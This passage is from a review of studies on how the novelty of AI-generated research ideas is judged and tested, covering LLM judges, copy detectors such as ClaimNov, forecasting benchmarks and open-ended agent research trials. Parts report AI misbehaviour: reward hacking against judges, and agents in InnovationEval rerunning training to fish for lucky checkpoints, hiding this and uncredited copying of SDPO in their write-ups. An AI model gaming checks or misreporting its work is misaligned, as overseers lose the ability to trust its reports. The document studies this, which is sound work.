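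Language models reconstructed each paper's question from its contributions and the gaps it identified in earlier work. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 50 questions and confirmed that the papers addressed all of them. The models under test received the earlier papers and wrote five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored all the questions.

For 50 papers, two experts then judged whether the authors' question or the best of GPT-5.5's five was less obvious, without knowing who had written each.

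| | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Second expert | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The judges' preference for GPT-5.5's best question doesn't prove that they favour machine writing, because the model had five entries against the authors' one, and the judges' own scores determined which was its best. A judge that scored all six questions at random, with no ties, would put one of the five on top 83% of the time, almost exactly Gemini's figure. The result does show that picking the highest-scoring question failed to produce one that the experts found less obvious than the authors'.

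Hindsight may have helped the authors' questions, because the models that reconstructed them had information about what each paper had achieved. The experts' explanation was that GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to the papers it had read. When the researchers asked the two judges specifically about this, they rated the authors' question as less tied to its sources in 82% and 90% of the pairs. The judges could therefore detect narrowness, but they did not mark a question down for it when asked about novelty.

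Sinhahajari and colleagues then removed some restrictive instructions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote broader questions. As a judge, the same model scored the broader questions lower for originality, at 1.90 out of 3 compared with 2.39 for the narrower ones. A system that used these scores to improve its questions would have gone back to the narrower ones.

### Reading the verdict before the model writes it

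If models give good reasons and bad scores, the useful information may be inside them already. In August 2026, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, tried to get it out before the model settled on a safe middle score. Their method has three steps:

1. The model reasons about an idea's novelty, using descriptions of the five categories without any numbers.
2. When the reasoning ends, a small program reads the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it has computed at that point, and predicts the category. The program is a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, trained on ideas that reviewers had scored.
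3. The researchers insert the predicted category into the text, and the model writes its justification.

On RINoBench, this method beat the best competing method by a relative average of 22.3% across nine open models, which would raise a score of 19 to about 23. Most of the models also used the extreme categories with this method, although the three Qwen3 models still never correctly identified an idea as not novel. Even the smallest model using the method, with four billion parameters, scored higher than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.5 did with an ordinary prompt.

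This is a real improvement from a very low base. The final F1 scores ranged from 20.0 to 25.2, so the best was about five points above random guesses that match how often reviewers gave each score. The average error did not fall, which matters to anyone relying on a particular score, although Schopf and colleagues correctly reply that this measure rewards cautious middle scores. The method also requires access to a model's hidden states, which the companies behind the strongest models don't provide.

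The program also probably doesn't detect a judgment that the model reached by reasoning, because for GPT-OSS-20B it did almost as well at the first word of the reasoning (22.7) as at the last (22.8). Perhaps it mostly learned which kinds of topic or description reviewers tend to score highly.

*AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) reports more favourable results for judges. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored the novelty of the problems and methods in 600 conference papers, and 94% to 97% of its scores were within one point of scores derived from the reviewers' comments. On RINoBench, however, a program that always answered 3 would be within one point 82% of the time. The 600 papers were also written by humans, and Sternlicht and colleagues found that a judge's success on human papers is a poor guide to its success on machine ideas.

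### Choosing ideas with a judge and then reporting its scores

Suppose a system writes 100 ideas, keeps the one that its judge scores highest, and reports that score as evidence of novelty. The winner will be partly a good idea and partly one that the judge overrated. If the judge's scores and scientists' ratings both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r*, then, measured in standard deviations,

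expected gain in scientists' ratings = *r* × expected gain in the judge's score

When a language model judges the novelty of 100 ideas, the top idea will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If the judge's scores correlate with scientists' ratings at 0.35, the highest correlation in Bao and colleagues' tests of language models, scientists would rate that idea only about 0.9 standard deviations above the average. The judge's score for the top idea would still be about 2.5 if the correlation were zero, because it depends on how many ideas the system wrote and not on how well the judge measures novelty.

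Using a second judge for the final evaluation helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The two judges in RQ-Bench agreed with each other on 52% of the pairs, but neither agreed with either expert on more than 40%. Checking one judge against the other would not catch the errors they share.

Comparisons between systems also depend on the judge and its prompt. Sternlicht and colleagues had judges compare ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 with ideas from the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, Opus won 38% of comparisons with the standard prompt and 67% with the prompt about reviewers. Ties counted as no win, which may explain part of the difference. A group could therefore find either system more original, depending on which reasonable-looking prompt it chose. GPT judges' results changed less, by at most about seven points, but that consistency doesn't show that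 their judgments were correct. In *AlphaIdeaBench*, all eight systems did so well on validity and feasibility that their overall ranking depends mostly on the judge's novelty scores.

Training a model on a judge's scores makes the problem worse, because the model learns what the judge overrates. *Debate as Reward* (2026) reports many cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher score without producing a better idea. The researchers tried more than fifty judge prompts and eventually had several agents debate each idea. Presentation alone can also raise scores. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites work in which rewriting a paper's rhetoric changed automated reviewers' scores while the reported content stayed the same.

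Judges can still be useful for sorting, since the better ones were right about most pairs with the standard prompt. But a better shortlist may come entirely from better selection, with the system generating the same ideas as before. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) recommends that expert comparisons report how many ideas each system generated and how it chose among them. To find out whether a system has become better at generating new ideas, researchers would also need to have blinded experts assess a random sample of its ideas, drawn before the judge selects any.

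## Comparing machine ideas with the published record

Opinions about an idea's novelty are hard to check, but once someone finds the original of a copied idea, anyone can compare the two. Novelty can't be proven this way, because a search that finds nothing may have missed an earlier source. Several groups have nevertheless compared machine ideas with research that people had already published or that they published later.

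### Thirteen experts look for the originals

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts in language research to assume that machine-written documents contained copied ideas and to look for the sources. Of the 50 documents, 36 were research proposals that the agent built by Si, Yang and Hashimoto wrote on topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were examples that developers had already made public: four proposals from the same agent and ten papers from the AI Scientist.

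The experts scored each document from 1 (completely new) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier papers' authors about every document that scored 4 or 5, and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed.

Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) had a confirmed score of 4 or 5. Including cases in which the authors could not be reached raises the share to 36%. Only two documents scored 1. Five of the 14 public examples were among the confirmed copies, although the developers had presumably chosen these examples to make a good impression.

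One of these examples was a research proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", about estimating how far to trust a language model's answers. Its method matched that of a 2023 paper, "Generating with Confidence", whose authors agreed that the two were the same. The proposal used new names for the parts, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's weighted adjacency matrix. Reviewers in Si and colleagues' study had not noticed the match, but they were rating novelty and had no particular reason to suspect a copy.

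People who are told to look for copying tend to find it, and the emails suggest that the experts sometimes overestimated it. The authors who gave a verdict upheld a score of 4 or 5 for 12 documents and lowered it for six. Those authors might also like seeing their own work in a machine's idea, so even the confirmed cases are open to dispute. However, the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources.

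A bigger problem is that nobody ran the same search on human research proposals. Researchers also reinvent ideas they have forgotten or never read about, so the study can't show that machines copy more often than people do. It does show that reviewers can rate an idea as novel even when it closely matches an earlier paper.

Gupta and Pruthi call these cases plagiarism, but their study didn't establish how the ideas got into the documents. The agent may have found the earlier paper in its literature search, in which case the idea was in its supplied material and the agent didn't generate it. It may have learned the idea in training. Or it may have reached the idea independently, which would make the idea new to the model even though it was already published.

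### Why the detectors missed the copies

These ideas had already passed the agent's own novelty check, which searches for similar papers, uses a language model to compare each idea with the ten closest, and discards the idea if any of them is substantially the same. The check removes only about 1% of research proposals.

To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as research proposals that looked new, then tested how many of the copies a detector would catch.

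| What the detector had besides the copy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| A search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Nothing | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models usually recognised a copy when they were given the original, so the main difficulty was finding the original. Assuming that each model recognises an original it finds as often as one it is given, Claude's searches found the right paper about 58% of the time and GPT-4o's about 77%. New terminology makes the search harder, because a search for "resonance graph" is unlikely to find a paper about weighted adjacency matrices. GPT-4o's score of 32.7% from memory is probably inflated, since it wrote the copies. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers, caught none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi tested on them.

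All 480 research proposals were copies, so a detector that labeled everything a copy would have scored 100%. A useful novelty check also has to avoid flagging new ideas as old.

### Splitting an idea into claims

In October 2026, *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* introduced a novelty check called ClaimNov and measured both kinds of error. Most checks judge an idea as a whole, but good papers often combine an established part with a new one. ClaimNov therefore looks for earlier versions of each part separately:

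1. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the research proposal and lists its main claims, usually two or three. It labels each as a problem, a method, a resource (such as a dataset) or a result.
2. For each claim, the program retrieves between 10 and 40 of the most similar claims of the same type from earlier papers, with at most one from each paper.
3. GPT-4o-mini rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (complete). The program converts these ratings to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
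4. The program combines the ratings into a coverage score for each claim, then combines the claims into a score for the whole idea.
5. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the claims, their closest matches and the ratings. It passes or rejects the idea, and names the earlier paper if it rejects it.

In the fourth step, the program sorts the ratings from highest to lowest, *e*₁ to *e*ₖ, and takes a weighted average in which each rating counts for a fixed fraction α of the one before:

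coverage = (*e*₁ + α*e*₂ + α²*e*₃ + … ) ÷ (1 + α + α² + … )

novelty = 1 − coverage

ClaimNov sets α at 0.5. Suppose it found only three earlier claims, rated 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The numerator is 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 1.0625 and the denominator is 1.75, so coverage is 0.61 and novelty is 0.39.

The program scores the whole idea by taking a weighted average of its claims' coverage, with weights of 0.4 for problems, 0.3 for results, 0.2 for methods and 0.1 for resources. If the claim above is a method, and the only other claim is a problem with a coverage of 0.25, the idea's coverage is (0.2 × 0.61 + 0.4 × 0.25) ÷ 0.6, or 0.37, and its novelty is 1 − 0.37, or 0.63. The researchers chose these weights for AI research and say that other fields would need different ones.

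The average can hide an exact copy. If one earlier claim covers a new claim completely and the other nine are unrelated, coverage is only about 0.50. In a worked example, a disguised copy of a published paper scored 0.52 for novelty even though the original was among the papers that ClaimNov searched. A genuine paper with one disputed claim scored 0.71, not much higher. The last step matters because Sonnet 4.6 detects that one paper covers most of the claims, which the average hides.

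### Rejecting copies without rejecting everything

The researchers tested ClaimNov and several older checks on two main sets of research proposals. For the first, Sonnet 4.6 disguised 95 recent conference papers in four ways each, which ranged from changing the tense to completely restructuring the paper around a different motivation. Each check searched a pool of up to 20 papers that included the original, so it should have rejected all 380 disguised versions.

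For the second set, Sonnet 4.6 generated 3,000 ideas from the abstracts of 30 conference papers, and another model compared them with earlier and later research. The researchers kept 400 ideas for which none of the contributions appeared in the closest earlier papers and at least one appeared in a later paper, so a check should have passed all of them.

| Novelty check | Disguised papers caught, of 380 | Later-published ideas wrongly rejected |
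|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' agent | 380 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist, first version | 380 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, second version | 362 | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 1.5% |

Most of the older checks caught copies only by rejecting many new ideas too. AutoResearchClaw, which compares keywords, made the opposite error of accepting copies as new. Its 85 catches appear to be mostly copies with very little rewording, since it caught none of the more heavily reworded ones. ClaimNov and CoI-Agent avoided both errors, but the difference between them on these two sets is too small to be sure which is better.

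ClaimNov's advantage is clearer with ideas that are only partly new. When the researchers added one published contribution to each of 100 new ideas, ClaimNov passed 91 and CoI-Agent passed 76. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also divides an idea before checking it. Its Scoop-Check tool looks separately for earlier versions of the idea's problem, mechanism, insight and field of application.

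The novelty check from Si and colleagues' agent rejected 96% of new ideas here, compared with about 1% of research proposals in normal use. The judge here was a newer model, and it received papers from a pool that the researchers had already filled with related work. It rejected an idea if even one of five papers matched. A novelty check's error rates therefore depend on the papers it receives, and one that looks lenient with a poor search may become far too strict with a good one.

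### Reworded papers are easier than real ideas

ClaimNov's 97% success rate probably doesn't carry over to ideas that agents write in normal use. Each disguised copy restated a complete paper, and the original was in a pool of no more than 20 papers. Gupta and Pruthi's detectors failed because they had to find the original among everything ever published, a difficulty that ClaimNov's test largely removes. On 40 of the most heavily disguised copies, ClaimNov caught 35 with the small pools but 28 when the researchers enlarged the pools to about 200 papers.

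A further test used 407 ideas that Sonnet 4.6 wrote without being told to copy and that another model matched to an earlier paper. ClaimNov rejected only 17.7% of them. ClaimNov's final judge rejected 55.0% when it read the closest abstracts without ClaimNov's analysis.

Some of these 407 ideas may be new, so a low rejection rate isn't necessarily bad. The researchers had people read 15 of them, and the readers considered nine to be old. A version of ClaimNov rejected one of those nine. The simpler judge rejected seven, but it also rejected three of the six that the readers considered new. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that ClaimNov raises few false alarms partly because it lets through old ideas that don't closely follow a single paper.

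The 400 later-published ideas have a similar problem. Readers checked 45 of them against the earlier papers and confirmed only 28 as new. Adjusted for how the researchers chose the 45, this implies that about 60% of the 400 were new. If so, ClaimNov should have rejected about 160, but it rejected only six in total. The true number of new ideas is uncertain, because only one reader checked each idea and a model from another company classed 305 of the 400 as new. ClaimNov is good at recognising a disguised version of an existing paper, but passing its check is weak evidence that an idea is new.

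### The future as a judge

The test of false alarms treated an idea as new if researchers published it later. Other studies treat later publication as a sign that the idea was also good. This lets testers score thousands of ideas without carrying any out or relying on machine judges, whose verdicts can shift with a small change in the prompt.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared two ways of getting ideas from Llama-3.3-70B on ten topics in AI. One system read a paper from before June 2023, searched for others from the same period, and then suggested an idea. The other received only the topic's name. Each wrote 100 ideas, which a program compared with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025.

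The program converts ideas and papers into embeddings and counts them as a match if their similarity is at least 0.96. Each matching paper then has a score:

score = 0.6 × (citations, scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 × (1 if it appeared at a leading conference, otherwise 0)

Each idea receives the score of its best-matching paper, or 0 if no paper matches. The system that read earlier papers averaged 0.297, and 81% of its ideas matched at least one paper, compared with 0.119 and 42% for the system without them. A language model judge rated the two systems' ideas almost equally on overall quality (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10).

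The formula gives citations less influence than its weights suggest. Citations are scored relative to the most cited paper in the pool, and most papers have a tiny fraction as many. A rarely cited paper at a leading conference scores about 0.40, while a paper elsewhere with half as many citations as the most cited one scores 0.30. The median idea from the better system scored 0.403, which is what we would expect if it had matched a rarely cited paper at a leading conference.

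The matches are also loose. Almost all the similarities between AI texts fell between 0.91 and 0.98, and at a threshold of 0.93 nearly every idea matched at least one paper. Even at 0.96, the better system's ideas matched nine papers each on average. Nine papers are unlikely to contain the same specific idea, so many of these matches probably show only a shared topic. A system that starts from a real paper has an advantage in finding a topic that people write about.

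Contamination is also a risk, because Llama's training data runs to December 2023 and could include papers from the first six months of the period the model was supposed to anticipate. Jiang presents this overlap as a safety margin, but the training data would need to end before June to rule out contamination. The study's best example is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, a widely cited method for controlling image generators that appeared in August 2023, within the overlap. Since both systems used the same model, contamination doesn't easily explain the gap between them, but it makes their scores unreliable as evidence of foresight.

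### What later publication cannot reward

Even a perfect version of this test would favour predictable ideas. If many groups are about to take the same obvious next step, a system can match many papers by suggesting it. An idea that nobody else would have had in the next thirty months scores 0, whether it is good or bad. Jiang calls this conformity bias and considers it an acceptable trade-off for measuring whether ideas anticipate real trends.

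The bias undermines one of the study's main conclusions. Among the better system's ideas, those that the language model judge rated as more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29), and Jiang concludes that such judges overvalue ideas that only sound novel. Jiang may well be right, but the correlation could be negative even with a perfect judge, because truly original ideas would also resemble fewer of the papers that other people went on to write. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether the judge is wrong about novelty or the score penalises it.

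Vague ideas can also score well, since a forecast such as "researchers will make language models more efficient" is bound to come true. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to five ideas per topic and checked them against later papers. Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1, but they also made broader forecasts, and the researchers could not establish how much of the advantage came from breadth.

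Anticipating other researchers is still a useful skill. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) trained small models to write research proposals that resembled later papers. The proposals' alignment with those papers rose by up to 10.6%, and experts also judged the proposals to be better. Sensible next steps make up much of science, and an assistant that reliably suggested them would save people time. But a high score on this kind of test means others were likely to have the idea anyway, which is close to the opposite of what most people mean by originality.

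### How far agents move from what they read

A single idea can be useful without being very original, but if thousands of researchers use the same few models, it matters whether the models' ideas as a whole cover new ground. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, studied this in May 2026 with 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. They combined five ways of organising an agent with GPT-5.4 and four smaller open language models.

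For each idea, an agent received five related papers from one research area. In all but the simplest set-up, the agent could also search for more papers from the same period or earlier. Every prompt included a request for novelty, and one required ideas that were "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

| Measure | Machine ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
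| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The distances are measured between embeddings, so a larger number means a greater difference in meaning. The first row shows the distance between the ideas and the starting papers, and the other three show the distance between the ideas and papers that later cited at least one starting paper.

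The machine ideas were more alike than human papers in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics. Ideas from two different models had an average distance of only 0.570, so switching models added little variety. Bao and colleagues similarly found a narrow range of hypotheses in models that answer without extended reasoning. GPT-5.4, the strongest model, had a narrower range than any smaller model.

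The second row is less convincing because people and agents had different tasks. The agents had to develop an idea from five papers, while a human paper counted even if it cited just one of the five for a minor technical detail. Such papers will naturally be further from the five. The third row also favours people, because the human papers came from the following year, when their authors already knew what colleagues were working on.

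The citation score is the weakest of the four measures. Nobody has cited the machine ideas, so Tang and Yang gave each one the average score of the 20 human papers most similar to it. They compared this average with the later papers' own citations instead of calculating both the same way. When they tested the method on human papers, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.155 with the actual scores.

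Differences between the agents are more informative, because the agents all had the same starting papers. The agent told to produce ideas "unlike anything seen before" moved furthest from those papers, with a distance of 0.382, and covered 25.0% of the next year's common keywords. The simplest agent, which used a single request and no search, stayed closest (0.265) but covered 33.1%. Asking for novelty made an agent's ideas more distant from the starting papers, but it didn't bring them closer to what researchers chose to do next. By Jiang's standard that would be a failure, though some of those distant ideas may be good and untried.

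Tang and Yang also had a language model separate each idea into a research question and its methods. About 90.4% of the ideas contained a method that was absent from the five starting papers, but only 10.5% contained a new question. An agent given papers on predicting battery life, for instance, might propose another way to predict it. The agents asked new questions more often in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences. There is no equivalent figure for the human papers, so we don't know how often people starting from the same papers would have asked a new question.

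### Nine hundred agents with their own journal

The agents in that study wrote ideas but did not test them. In November 2026, *A Society of AI Scientists*, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, described 936 agents that ran their own experiments over twelve weeks. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that people at 35 real laboratories operated the agents. These people chose the research topics and provided the computers and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Together, the 936 agents produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and exchanged about 9,500 messages.

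Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's but introduced far fewer new concepts. The study supports both claims, but each needs a qualification.

Two Gemini models scored 202 agent papers and 202 human preprints on matched subjects out of 10, without seeing who had written them. The agent papers scored 2.01 points higher on experimental rigour and 2.08 higher on whether the claims fitted the evidence. The human preprints scored 0.39 higher on novelty and 0.30 higher on significance. However, the agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones overall. The replication process, which people designed, may therefore explain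 more of the result than the agents' abilities do.

The agents were good at finding mistakes when they could run the code. In the last week, one laboratory's agents started a journal. Its agent editor read the code behind three submissions and found a serious flaw in each. One program that supposedly verified answers was looking them up in the answer key. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own paper, found that answers had leaked into its test, and withdrew the paper. Reviewers that read only the text did much worse. They spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

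The evidence that agents introduce fewer new concepts than humans comes from one subject, continual learning, which studies how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones. Maier reports that 20% of the agents' 125 studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem setting, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. Only 11% of the agent studies offered a solution that beat the best existing one, compared with 76% of the human papers.

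These gaps probably overstate the difference, because leading conferences had accepted all 166 human papers, and conferences look for new methods that beat old ones. The agents' studies had gone through no such selection. The agents also had less reason to seek positive results, since their community gave negative results the same credit, and only 22.6% of all their studies reported support for the main hypothesis. The human preprints are a fairer comparison because not all of them had passed conference review, and they scored less than half a point higher on novelty than the agents' studies. But two machine judges gave those novelty scores, which may be too high or too low.

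Most of the agents' continual learning studies only diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves. When agents and people investigated the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others in the field could use. Working as a community didn't obviously help the agents build on one another's ideas, since their citation chains were no longer than expected by chance. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring alternatives.

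## Agents given an open research problem

The 936 agents built many of their own tests, so their results are hard to judge. Other researchers give agents a problem that people have also worked on, along with computing power and several days to use it. They don't provide a method, so the agents have to choose an approach, run the experiments and decide when they have an answer.

### Searching for a method the models had never seen

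*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results of InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Models had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which a language model learns to do particular tasks well. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used for training, and no internet access.

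Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method. In the usual trial-and-error training, a model attempts a problem and receives only a signal of whether its answer was right, which gives little information about where a long answer went wrong. With SDPO, the model also receives feedback, such as the error message from a program it wrote. It then goes over its attempt again with the feedback in view, and the training adjusts it towards what it would have written if it had had the feedback from the start.

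The paper on SDPO was too recent to be in either model's training data, so an agent that arrived at the same method would have had an idea that was new to the model, though already published. An agent could also succeed with a different method, because the score was the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent's method achieved.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing technique. But it also made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the permitted part of the method, the share fell to 15%. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to the longer report, Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). If the existing technique solved 50% of a set of problems and SDPO solved 60%, Sol's 15% share would correspond to solving 51.5% of them, and Fable 5's 2% share to solving 50.2%. Even Sol's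 small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that it had access to.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the agents stopped making progress, they reran almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, but they barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had drawn on.

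Someone who read only the write-ups might have recorded both methods as new. Owen and Bye could trace the ideas to earlier work because they also had the models' reasoning. Gupta and Pruthi had only finished documents, so they could identify copies but not explain how the copying happened.

### Knowing the method was not enough

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch AI had finished its report. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. For them, the task tested whether they could recall a published method and make it work.

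GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account, but it had searched the code it was given for that name. Without the logs, a reader could have mistaken its score for evidence of a discovery. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several bad results. It then presented as its main innovation a change that had contributed little to its score.

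Neither model matched the original paper's result, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's text. A model could therefore think of SDPO and still score badly because it couldn't get the method to work. The scores of 15% and 2% show that the agents' research fell short, but the evidence that they lacked new ideas comes from their logs.

The comparison also lacks a human control group. Epoch AI picked SDPO after it had already succeeded, and many people who look for a better training method never find one. If a hundred human teams had received the same task and the same 3,000 hours, most might also have fallen well short. The comparison used only one hidden method, so the results might have been different with another paper.

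### Two questions from unpublished papers

InnovationEval requires a number to improve, and many research questions don't have one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used what they call a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper and writes its own paper. The original authors then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can use the internet freely because the original findings are not online.

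The researchers took one question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second was how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional GPU credit.

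Kirgis and colleagues state that the authors gave no hints about promising paths. The two questions given to the agent contained no hypothesis, but they did narrow the search slightly. The first asked for a method that changes the model's weights rather than its temporary internal activity, which ruled out a rival approach. The second listed four features of the table models and described a detector that ignored them as wasting information.

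The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

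The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five failings:

| Failing | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what a publishable paper needs | Both agents relied heavily on small, artificial or hand-picked data |
| Uncreative responses to problems | When reviews criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims |
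| Failure to backtrack | One agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never tried another |
| Poor awareness of resources | Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent |
| Drifting away from instructions | Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit |

The list does not include a lack of initial ideas. Both research teams found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. Nobody had supplied these hypotheses, so the agents had generated them.

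Many of the agents' next mistakes were in choosing which ideas to keep. The agent studying personality traits planned to spend about 40 hours comparing three methods, but after five hours it settled on the first one it tried. The agent working on the alarm discarded its approaches after small experiments, then argued that no signal from inside the model could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this a "huge leap". If an experiment is so small that it detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that relies on it will discard a correct hypothesis 70% of the time.

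The agent also generated worse hypotheses as the work continued. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The study's coauthors disagree about whether this was a lack of creativity, poor reasoning or committing to one view too early.

The agents regularly sent drafts to a second copy of the model that saw only the paper itself, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. Its criticisms overlapped with those of the human reviewers, so the agents must have been aware of the problems, but they treated serious flaws and minor ones alike. This suggests that models recognise bad research more easily than they improve it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would have given the same verdicts.

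### When the graders have their own answer

The graders were coauthors of the evaluation, had spent months on their own answers, and knew that an AI had written the papers they were grading. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that the idea for the method came from coauthors at the UK AI Security Institute, where two of the graders work. Some of the core team had also argued publicly that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon, which they disclose as a possible bias.

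These biases probably did not change the verdicts, because the agents' own reviewers also rejected the papers and named many of the same faults. They are more of a concern for the favourable finding about the first hypotheses. In Bao and colleagues' survey, authors rated hypotheses as more probable when those hypotheses resembled their own, and these agents' hypotheses resembled the graders'.

Two questions are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the one about the alarm with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, Codex. The new agent found real data, where the earlier one had mostly used artificial data. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mainly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It produced another weak negative paper.

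As with InnovationEval, no people did the same task under the same conditions. The original authors had much more time, and a capable researcher with six days might also have failed to produce a NeurIPS paper. The instructions also required a paper, so an agent with no good answer couldn't simply report that it had none.

### Most of the human gain from familiar ingredients

Agents do much better when they have a precise score and many small improvements to find. The AI company Prime Intellect tested 18 models on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs, some longer than eight days. The agents had a working training program but no internet access, and they knew that a better method existed.

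The starting program needed 3,290 training steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%. But Prime Intellect reports that no run produced a fundamentally new method, and that every ingredient of the winning programs resembled something in the literature. Typical improvements were keeping the learning rate high for longer or averaging the model's weights near the end of training.

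Cutting off the agents' internet access did not make their ideas more original. Agents had struggled to find new ideas in the company's earlier experiments, and the company suspected they were paying too much attention to other people's entries. Without access to those entries, the agents still came up with known kinds of improvement, presumably because they had learned about these in training.

Almost every model found the same winning ideas, so scores differed mainly because of how the models tested them. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one unlucky run or after a crash caused by their own bug. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. These are mostly selection skills, and the agents in the shadow evaluations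 often lacked them.

This is a company's account of its own experiment, and the company has a product to promote. In its results, Kimi K3 did better with the company's agent software (52%) than with Kimi's (46%). But the company has published its logs and code, so others can check the scores. It usually started at least three runs of each model and continued the most promising, so the ranking compares each model's best run rather than its typical one.

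Fable 5 achieved 82% of the human gain in the speedrun but only 2% in InnovationEval. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have lowered its InnovationEval score. But judging by the speedrun, it could still do this kind of work well. A likelier explanation is that an agent can close most of the speedrun gap by accumulating known improvements, whereas matching SDPO required one substantial new method or something equally effective. A percentage of human progress is therefore weak evidence of originality unless we know what the human progress consisted of.

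### Fewer experiments than the experts

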